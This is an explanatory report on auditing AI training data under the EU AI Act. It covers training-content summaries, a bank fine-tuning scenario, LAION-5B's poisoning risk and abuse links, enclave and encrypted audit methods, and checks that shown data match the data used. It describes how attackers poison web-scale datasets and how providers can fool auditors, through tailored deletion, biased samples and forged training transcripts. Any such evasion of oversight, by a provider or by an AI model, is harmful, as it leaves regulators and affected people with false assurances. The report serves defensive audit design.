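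The summary can't answer most questions about bias. The provider must describe the languages in the data, which may tell an auditor where to test for poor performance. The provider has to mention demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give, so a complete summary can omit whether older people hardly appear in the data. For backdoors, the list of domains shows where an attacker could have planted text, but the template has no question about how the provider screened for poisoned examples.

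The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticised the template after repeated calls for more detail. The Commission defends the template by saying that it had to protect trade secrets and that the Act requires only a summary. It recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. That would be a limited form of membership access, but it is voluntary. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to explore further ways for rightsholders to get information and to review the template if necessary.

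### How well providers have complied

The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

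They scored each document on up to 242 points, grouped under transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. (Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft still has time to publish a proper summary.)

Many more public summaries of training data appeared once the AI Office could impose fines. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The average grade was C for transparency and lower for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. An auditor who doesn't know the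 version can't tell which pages the model learned from, so can't search them for planted text.

Later in August the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary, Euractiv reported. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. The lab found no summary for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The best grades went mostly to smaller European developers, several of which also publish their data.

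These grades measure how well providers answered the template's questions. The researchers could not compare the answers with the data, so a clear and complete summary could score well even if it were false. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check the training data work by work.

### A bank builds on an open-weight model

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on 60,000 past loans to predict which applicants will repay. Only the model's developer has seen the pretraining data. The bank starts using the system in 2028.

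The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The bank built the system for its own use and under its own name, so it is the provider and must meet Article 10. It is also the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system, so before first use it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. It must also tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide.

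The bank is clearly responsible for the 60,000 loan records. The financial supervisor can demand them and may notice that they show whether approved applicants repaid but contain no outcomes for applicants the bank rejected, perhaps unfairly.

It is unsettled who is responsible for the pretraining data. The Act defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Most of the parameters in the bank's system were fitted on the pretraining text, so on a literal reading Article 10 covers that text, and the bank is responsible for trillions of words it has never seen. The bank could reply that Article 10 governs how a provider develops its own system, and that it developed this one with 60,000 loans. If the bank had only written prompts and trained nothing, it could also cite Article 10(6), which limits the data rules to testing data when development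 involves no training. A supervisor could answer that somebody trained the model, and that the exception was not meant to cover cases where someone else did the training.

The bank's right to information from the developer is just as unclear. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement and expressly excludes general-purpose models from its open-source exemption. But Article 53(2) frees the same developer from preparing information for companies that build on its model. The developer could argue that a duty to supply that information under another article would make the exemption pointless, and that its only agreement with the bank is the licence, which anyone accepts by downloading the model. The bank has the better argument on the wording, because the legislators kept general-purpose models within Article 25(4). That argument may not help much against a developer with no representative in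 the EU. Article 25(4) also requires "necessary information" without mentioning datasets, so even a cooperative developer could send only a description of the data.

Developers now have less reason to cite privacy law as an excuse for not checking for bias. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data for this purpose. According to the European Parliament and Council's preamble to the July 2026 amendments, providers of other AI models may now do so where strictly necessary.

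If the supervisor wants the pretraining data, it can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model. The bank could also complain through a reporting channel that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened for companies that build on other providers' models. If neither step produces anything, the supervisor must decide whether the bank can show compliance by testing the finished system or can't comply without the data, and the text of the Act supports either decision.

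The bank also can't expect much from the public summary. The Commission's guidelines would treat the bank as the provider of a new general-purpose model if its fine-tuning had used more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Fine-tuning on sixty thousand loans uses far less than that. Even if the bank had passed the threshold, its own summary would cover only the data it added and name the model it started from.

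The bank could reduce the legal risk by using the language model only to extract incomes and debts from applicants' documents, and calculating the score with a simple classifier trained only on the bank's records. The supervisor could then examine all the data behind the score and test separately whether extraction errors are more common for some groups.

### What open weights give an auditor

With open weights, the supervisor can still run the same test applications through the original model and the bank's version to see whether a gap between groups existed before fine-tuning. It can also fine-tune the original model again on a corrected version of the bank's data and measure the remaining gap. If most of the gap remains, the original model is a likely source, although a proxy such as postcode could have the same effect. With a closed model, the supervisor would need the developer's cooperation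 for either experiment.

Supporters of open release have other good arguments. Outsiders can test a downloaded model without asking permission, and the developer can't alter the replies or quietly change the version during testing. The bank saves the cost of building its own model and can keep applicants' records on its own computers. Hundreds of researchers may study a popular open-weight model, at no cost to the developer.

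But an auditor who has only the open weights can't audit the training data, so if they find signs of a backdoor, they can't look for the examples that planted it. Open models are also harder to repair. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but neither it nor the developer can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

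### Models released with their data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the pretraining data for its Olmo language models, along with the training code and intermediate versions of each model. An auditor can count how often the data mention a group and search every document for a suspected trigger. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but doesn't prove that the model learned it there. To test that, an auditor could remove the passage and resume training from an intermediate version, which takes far less computing power than starting again.

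The Swiss AI Initiative, led by two public universities, published the weights and training code for its Apertus models. It also released the scripts that prepared the data, so that auditors can rebuild the dataset from public sources without the initiative republishing all of it. The rebuilt copy may differ from the original if a source has changed since.

Either release would put the bank in a much stronger position than an open-weight model with secret data. But fully open models usually perform less well than the best open-weight ones, and the bank or its supervisor would have to pay for searching trillions of words.

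### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

The best-known open dataset that outsiders have audited is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Researchers found bias in LAION-5B. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared captions from the English part of the dataset with those in LAION's earlier set of 400 million images, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger set.

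The format also made poisoning easy. The list contains web addresses, some on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone who buys such a domain can put a different picture at the old address, and a developer who downloads the images later will train on it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the smaller LAION set, or about 40,000 images.

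The most serious discovery came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. An auditor can't lawfully collect and look through such images, so Thiel used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and sent likely matches to a Canadian child protection centre for checking. He needed the whole list because a random sample of a million of its 5.85 billion links would have had only about a 16% chance of containing any of the 1,008 confirmed entries.

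LAION withdrew the dataset when Thiel's report appeared. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after child protection organisations supplied lists of known links and fingerprints. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had confirmed.

For more than a year, LAION distributed a list that included links to illegal images. Human Rights Watch checked less than 0.0001% of the entries and also found links to identifiable photographs of Brazilian children. These are strong reasons to screen a dataset before publishing it, but not to keep it secret, because a company that had crawled the same websites privately could have held the same images without any outsider finding out.

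The cleaned list did not change the models already trained on the old one. Thiel recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards, but people had already downloaded the model and built many others from it.

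## Letting auditors query data without handing it over

LAION could remove its dataset from its website, but people who had already downloaded it still had their copies. A provider that gives an auditor a copy of its training data takes a similar risk on a smaller scale. It can reduce that risk by keeping the data and letting the auditor run tests in a supervised room, through remote queries, inside a secure enclave or on encrypted records. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data the computer's operator can't read.

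| Arrangement, from most to least exposing | Who must trust whom | What can leak | Main cost | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The provider trusts the auditor's honesty and security | Everything | A contract and storage | Any dataset the auditor can store |
| Supervised room | The provider trusts visitors; the auditor trusts the provider to load the right data | What visitors remember or note down | Travel, staff and equipment | Several hundred terabytes of text at OpenAI |
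| Remote queries | The auditor trusts the provider to run the code on the real data | Whatever the answers reveal, and the auditor's methods | Staff time to review each query | Over 200,000 documents |
| Secure enclave | Both sides trust the chip's manufacturer and the software they have checked | The data, if the chip or software has a flaw | Code review and legal agreements | A commercial language model on one graphics processor, but no training data |
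| Encrypted joint computation | Each side trusts the other to enter real data and follow the procedure | Whatever the totals reveal | Specialist programming for each type of calculation | 20 million records matched with 20 million others |

### Copies and supervised rooms

An auditor with a copy of the data can read examples, correct a mistake in a test and rerun it without asking anyone, but the provider's only protection is a contract. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* says it is almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops software for querying data remotely, so it has an interest in making this claim, but a provider with valuable pretraining data will probably agree.

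The same guide describes the supervised rooms at the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A researcher obtains special sworn status, enters the building without electronic devices and analyses the data on a secure computer. They then submit their code and leave without any results. A staff member reviews the project, runs the code and sends the researcher the output. This is stricter than the court rules for inspecting OpenAI's data, which let visitors note down statistics themselves.

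Supervised rooms are expensive because auditors must travel to them and the host must supervise each visit, and each additional auditor costs about as much as the first. Staff who read the auditor's code also learn what the auditor is looking for. However, a room is the only arrangement, other than giving the auditor a copy of the data, that normally lets the auditor browse the examples. An auditor may need to read the applications in a hiring dataset, for example, to judge whether managers' decisions were prejudiced.

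### Remote queries and mock data

A provider can put the data on a server that auditors query remotely, so nobody has to travel. In the simplest version, auditors choose from a fixed menu of queries, such as the number of applicants in each age group. Many auditors can use the same menu at little expense, but they can't ask anything its designers left out.

OpenMined's open-source library PySyft is more flexible because auditors write their own queries as Python programs. They develop these queries on mock data, which have the same columns and formats as the real data but invented contents. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers used PySyft in 2023 to study whether the algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video platform, favoured suggestive videos. The researchers explained their method and submitted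 their code, which Dailymotion reviewed and ran on its records of recommendations. The results showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides avoided a lengthy legal review.

### The EleutherAI trial

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to try this method on a language model's training data. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a private set with a lot of material on the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These biological agents were fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator had to find out whether the training data contained information about the three agents.

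The evaluator studied mock documents, wrote a search program and tested it on them. The evaluator then submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes. After approval, the program ran on the private documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected the results and gave the evaluator a summary, but none of the documents.

The program used a standard keyword method called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. In its basic form, a word's weight in a document is

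(number of times the word occurs in the document) × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of documents in the dataset and n the number that contain the word. If 20 of 200,000 documents contain "subtilis", each occurrence counts for 9.2. A word that half the documents contain counts for only 0.7.

EleutherAI reports that the search flagged roughly 60 documents. (The separate searches returned 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.03% of the documents, or about 140 in total, so either they overlapped heavily or the figure of 60 refers to one search.) It measured precision, the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that were flagged. The number of relevant documents equals the number flagged times precision, divided by recall. The last column shows this number for a search that flags 60 documents.

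| Search term | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents if there are 60 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 60 (47 found, 13 missed) |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 | 11 (7 found, 4 missed) |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 | 22 (13 found, 9 missed) |

An auditor who receives only the number of hits can't tell these cases apart. Someone reading the documents would soon notice if, for example, "RSV" stood for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, and would correct the search. EleutherAI found that many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, and suggests that a developer could release a small sample so the auditor can see what went wrong.

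EleutherAI could measure precision and recall because it already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a company's private data doesn't know this. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to test a search independently before they submit it, for instance on public text. If the private data has similar wording, the search may have similar recall there. Its precision is less likely to be similar, because precision falls when relevant documents are rarer.

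The trial was meant only to establish whether the data contained the agents at all, and the search was good enough for that. A search with no hits would have been harder to interpret, because documents copied from one source tend to use the same wording, so a keyword search may miss all of them at once. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* adds that evaluators still need a way to confirm that their program ran as agreed on the promised data.

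### Differential privacy

Totals that look harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Suppose an auditor asks how many applicants the managers rejected, and then how many they rejected excluding 61-year-olds from one postcode. If only one applicant is a 61-year-old from that postcode, the difference between the answers shows whether the managers rejected that person.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to every answer. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

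Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ].

With ε = 0.1, including a particular person's data can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make an answer up to 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a simple count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε provides this guarantee, and 95% of the time it changes the count by no more than about 3/ε.

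The data owner usually sets a total ε, called the privacy budget, which all the answers share. Suppose the budget is 1 and the hiring dataset of 20,000 applications contains 8,000 from women and 50 from people over sixty:

| Questions sharing the budget equally | Usual error in each answer | Reported number of women | Reported number over sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 3 | 7,997 to 8,003 | 47 to 53 |
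| 10 | up to 30 | 7,970 to 8,030 | 20 to 80 |
| 100 | up to 300 | 7,700 to 8,300 | Too uncertain to use |

With ten questions, the auditor can still see that older applicants are underrepresented, because a representative dataset would contain about 1,600 of them. But the auditor can't find out how the managers treated the 50 who are included, because an error of 30 could make ten interviews look like none or forty. In a NIST (2025) news release, Gary Howarth says that small groups "tend to stand out more", so protecting them may take more noise. The noise therefore often obscures the results most for the people a bias audit most needs to examine.

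The noise also hides rare documents. An auditor who already suspects a particular trigger could detect 250 poisoned documents containing it with a single question. If the auditor had to try 100 phrases, errors of up to 300 would hide those 250 documents. A single poisoned document would be undetectable even with one question, because the method guarantees that the presence of any one record stays hidden.

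Auditors can make a budget last longer by choosing questions carefully. Each applicant belongs to only one age group, so a complete table of counts by age uses no more of the budget than one count. The auditor can also use more of the budget on the smallest groups. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes remote queries in which the data owner set the budget and PySyft enforced it automatically. An owner could choose a budget too small for the audit to find anything, so the auditor should calculate the likely errors before agreeing to it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on assessing such a system.

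### How an enclave proves which code ran

In a remote query, the auditor has to take the provider's word that it ran the right program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can supply evidence. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

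When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the auditing program, before running that layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints together with a random number that the auditor has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The auditor then compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. This check is only meaningful if the auditor, or someone they trust, can build the same software from public source code and get identical fingerprints.

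The signed report also contains an encryption key that the enclave just created. Each side uses it to set up a protected channel to that enclave, and sends its secrets only if the fingerprints match. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the computer can't read it. Both sides then review the code, and the enclave runs it only after both approve. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

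An enclave can also protect the auditor's secrets. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) criticize earlier proposals for protecting the developer but letting it watch the whole audit, which would allow it to prepare for the test. In an enclave, an auditor could upload a private list of suspected triggers while the provider uploads the training data, and neither would see the other's data. Trask and colleagues also let a code owner hide part of the code, provided the software can confirm that the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out.

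### Enclave trials from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested the procedure in 2024 with the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the code.

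Computing in an enclave was much more expensive on older hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a language model with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs such models. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory. GPUs with built-in enclaves now add less than 5% to the computing needed, according to Trask and colleagues.

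In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way. The model ran on a single NVIDIA GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either.

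According to the technical report, some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signs and checks the report on what the enclave is running. The trial therefore shows that a company and an evaluator who broadly trust each other can prevent accidental leaks, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would need stronger evidence.

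These trials all tested finished models, but the same steps would work for training data. The 20,000 job applications would easily fit in an enclave. A pretraining dataset of several hundred terabytes would need many machines, or a program that reads it piece by piece. Trask and colleagues plan to link many enclaves next. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations that could inform voluntary standards.

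Enclaves can still have security flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in the enclaves that WhatsApp uses for private AI processing (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One was that the system loaded some configuration files after taking its fingerprint. Someone inside Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to load malicious code without changing the fingerprint. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything that can affect the program, and check that the fingerprint covers all of it. Both sides also still depend on the chip's manufacturer. Running an audit on several makes of chip would make a false result harder to produce, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one chip could leak the data.

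### Calculating on encrypted records

Two organisations can also combine their data without special hardware. LinkedIn developed such a method to find out whether its AI systems treat ethnic groups differently. Only about 6% of its US members had stated their ethnicity, so it estimated probabilities for the others from surnames and postcodes. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, describe how a team with these probabilities and a team with the AI system's results compared them:

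1. Each team encrypts its members' identifiers with its own secret key, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member who appears in both tables ends up with the same code in each. The ethnicity team can match the rows without knowing whom they describe.
2. The results team encrypts its numbers with a method that allows addition. Anyone can combine the encrypted forms of 1, 0 and 1 into an encrypted 2 without being able to read any of them.
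3. The ethnicity team weights each encrypted result by the probability that the member belongs to a given group, and adds up the weighted results. It sends back one encrypted total for each of six groups.
4. The results team decrypts the totals, from which it can compare the groups.

Matching a million records with a million others took about eight minutes, and matching 20 million with 20 million took less than an hour. The method can compute only weighted sums, such as average scores or error rates.

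LinkedIn also adds noise to the stated ethnicities at the start, with ε = 4.5, replacing a member's answer with a random other group 5.26% of the time. This has little effect on averages, but the formal privacy guarantee is weak because e^4.5 is about 90. LinkedIn relies on other rules too, such as a minimum number of records and a ban on repeating a measurement with only a few records changed.

Both teams worked for LinkedIn, so this was an internal audit. A public body that holds data on people's ethnicity could use the same method with an employer that holds records of its hiring decisions. The public body would still have to trust the employer to enter the real decisions.

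A zero-knowledge proof removes part of that need for trust. The provider runs an agreed test on its hidden data and produces a proof that it calculated the result correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies this to training data as well as weights. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proving an entire training run still takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. Its method needs less computation because it tests the finished model instead, and it takes 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. Since both sides must agree on the test beforehand, such proofs are better for confirming a specific claim than for exploring an unfamiliar dataset.

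### How these arrangements go wrong

The provider can refuse a query. Every deployment of PySyft up to early 2025 let the owner do so, according to Beers and Toner, who want laws that would compel owners to allow important research. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer in a voluntary audit can walk away if it dislikes the evaluator's terms. They suggest a neutral intermediary who can see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, although developers may not want to give up that much control. A market surveillance authority does not have to accept a refusal when it uses its power under the EU AI Act to see a high-risk system's data. An auditor without legal powers should at least insist on publishing a list of refused queries.

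A program written using mock data can give wrong results on the real data. Suppose the mock hiring table gives an age for every applicant, but the real one records a missing age as 99. A program that counts people over sixty would then include everyone whose age is missing. If there are 1,500 of them, the auditor would report 1,550 older applicants instead of 50 and conclude that the data are representative. Before running the main test, auditors should ask for the number of missing values, the range of each column and the codes it uses.

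Approved answers can reveal more than the provider intended. Enclaves and encryption protect data during a calculation, but they do not limit what the result reveals. A program could return whole documents disguised as statistics, and a reviewer who checks queries one at a time may not notice that a hundred individually harmless answers together reveal confidential information. Providers therefore have a good reason to limit the number and detail of answers, even though this makes the audit less thorough.

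The most serious limitation for an auditor is being unable to read the examples. Bucknall and colleagues note that looking up individual items may be enough to find copyrighted works, but probably not to identify harmful content comprehensively. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. Their argument is convincing for questions an auditor can answer by counting records, but less so when the auditor has to read personal ones.

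For such questions, the provider can combine remote queries with supervised reading. In the hiring case, an auditor could use queries to find where managers interviewed men more often than women with similar qualifications, then spend a day in a supervised room reading 200 of the applications involved and the managers' notes on them.

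## Checking that the data shown are the data used

An auditor can read applications in a supervised room, or run a program in a secure enclave, and still be examining the wrong dataset. The provider might have deleted the worst examples, loaded only a favourable part of the data, or substituted a different dataset. It might also have loaded a later version by mistake.

A company that knows what inspectors will look for has to change very little, as a case from online advertising shows. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which regulators can search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although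 Meta had not started screening ads systematically. A provider that knows an auditor's search terms could clean its training data in the same way.

### How a biased dataset can produce a fair-looking sample

Suppose managers interviewed 40% of the 12,000 men in the hiring dataset and 25% of the 8,000 women. A random sample of 2,000 rows would include about 480 interviewed men out of 1,200 and 200 interviewed women out of 800. The provider could instead pick 408 interviewed men out of 1,200 and 272 interviewed women out of 800. Both interview rates would then be 34%, but the share of women and the total of 680 interviews would be about the same as in a random sample.

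A careless version of this trick leaves traces. If the women whom managers interviewed had more experience than the women they didn't, adding more of them makes the women in the sample more experienced on average than those in the full dataset. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents an algorithm that hides such traces. It fixes how many people to take from each combination of group and decision, then chooses individuals so that the sample is as close as possible to the full dataset in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement of records needed to turn one set into the other.

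In a simulated lending example, the algorithm cut the gap between two groups from 0.20 to less than 0.10. At the best setting, a standard statistical test flagged the data about 5% of the time, its normal false-alarm rate. The algorithm also chose 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records so that the risk ratings of Black and white defendants differed much less than in the full data. The chosen records were as close to a separate reference set as a random sample would have been.

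The tests failed partly because the detector's reference data contained no decisions, so the detector could compare people's characteristics, such as income, but not how decisions differed between groups. Tests that compared many characteristics at once were too weak to help.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, gave the detector much more information. In their set-up, a supervisory authority has the full dataset, including the decisions, and applies seven tests to the sample that a company gave its auditor. The company wants to show an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and knows which tests the authority will use. The company succeeded on three of seven datasets. On a dataset about bank account fraud, it raised the ratio from 0.35 to 1.00 with a sample of a tenth of the records, and to 0.80 with a fifth. On a dataset about public health coverage,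 it raised the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.35 with a tenth and could not improve it with a fifth.

Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend larger samples and advise auditors not to let the company choose them. An authority that has the full dataset can calculate the ratio from all the records, so the tests are mainly useful for finding out whether the company misled its auditor, though the full dataset may also be a cleaned copy.

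### Reconciling counts and tracing records

The easiest check is to compare row counts. If the hiring classifier's training log shows 200 steps of 100 examples per pass through the data, the classifier was trained on 20,000 rows. A provider that shows the auditor 17,000 rows has to explain the missing 3,000.

The same calculation works for a language model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small language model for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens in total. This was slightly less than one pass through the data, so a dataset of 6 billion tokens could not be the one they used. An auditor can also check dates, because a document written after training ended can't have been part of it.

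Matching totals are only moderate evidence that the data shown are the data used. For *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about driving scenes, researchers recovered a training file with 12,297 labels. The number of labels for each of the four possible answers matched the training log exactly. But nobody had recorded a fingerprint of the file during training, so someone could have reworded the questions later without changing the totals. A dishonest provider could also edit the log, so an auditor should compare it with records that other companies hold, such as bills for computing time.

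The auditor next traces individual records in both directions. They pick rows from the dataset and look for the original applications in the employer's recruitment system, which exposes invented or altered rows. They also pick applications from the recruitment system and look for them in the dataset, which exposes deletions. A provider that had deleted embarrassing rows would pass the first check, because every remaining row is real.

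Some applications will be missing for good reasons, such as being duplicates that the provider removed. The auditor can run the provider's cleaning program on the original records and see whether it produces the same table. For web text, they can compare each document with an archived copy of its page, if the provider has recorded which version it used.

### Fixing the data before the audit

A provider can make later changes detectable with a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the dataset that it fixes in advance. One common method works as follows:

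1. The provider adds a secret random number to each row and calculates a hash of the result. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a person's details and checking the guess against the hash.
2. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last fingerprint its root.
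3. It lodges the root with a regulator or in a public register that records the date. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the root.
4. When an auditor asks for a row, the provider hands over the row, its random number and the neighbouring fingerprints on the way to the root. The auditor recalculates the root. If anyone has changed the row, the result won't match.

For 20,000 rows, the auditor needs only 15 neighbouring fingerprints to check one row. For a trillion documents, they would need 40.

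The provider should deposit the root when training starts, and certainly before anyone announces an audit. If it calculates the root only after the auditor contacts it, it has had time to clean the data.

The auditor should wait until the provider has lodged the root, then draw the sample using random numbers that neither side controls. If the provider can't produce one of the chosen rows, the auditor should record a failure and not accept a substitute. If the provider could benefit from knowing which rows interest the auditor, as Meta did with search terms, the auditor can hide the choice with private information retrieval. The provider runs an encrypted calculation over the whole table, and the auditor decrypts only the chosen row. Godinot and colleagues use this method to stop a provider from tailoring a model's answers to an audit. They cite a version that also lets the auditor confirm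 that the provider is still using the table it fixed earlier.

A commitment doesn't prove that the model was trained on the committed data, because a provider could lodge the root of a clean dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records, after each training step, which documents the step used and a fingerprint of the resulting parameters. The paper acknowledges that such a ledger doesn't verify that the training ran as recorded. To check that, someone has to repeat at least part of the training.

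### Proof of training data

An auditor can repeat the whole training run of a small hiring classifier in minutes and compare the resulting parameters with those of the provider's model. The auditor and provider need to agree on how to generate the starting parameters. Otherwise, the provider could claim that training started from the finished model and declare any dataset as the training data.

Repeating the training of large models would cost far too much. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Their alternative, which they call proof of training data, checks a run in parts:

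1. Before training, the provider hashes every example and combines the hashes with a random number to form a seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one example would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that fits the finished model.
2. During training, the provider saves copies of the parameters at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The examples used between two checkpoints form a segment.
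3. The provider gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and runs inexpensive tests on every segment.
5. The auditor re-runs suspicious segments and some random ones. They start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal, because the same hardware doesn't give exactly the same result each time.

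The inexpensive tests work because a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

If the transcript is honest, M tends to jump at the checkpoint just after the segment that contained d, and then gradually declines.

| What the provider does | What can expose it |
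|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | An unusually large change in the parameters at the join; M is low for all the data before it |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones | M doesn't jump for the data it claims to have used |
| Claims examples that it left out | Too many of the declared examples show little or no jump in M |
| Adds examples that it does not declare | A re-run gives different parameters; a large addition to a few segments also changes the parameters unusually fast |

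The test for omitted examples also gives an upper limit on how many are missing. The auditor sets a threshold for the change in M between two checkpoints so that, say, 10% of held-out examples fall below it. If 3% of the declared examples fall below it, the provider left out at most about 30% of the segment (0.03 ÷ 0.10). This is only an upper limit, so the auditor has to re-run the segment to find out whether anything is missing.

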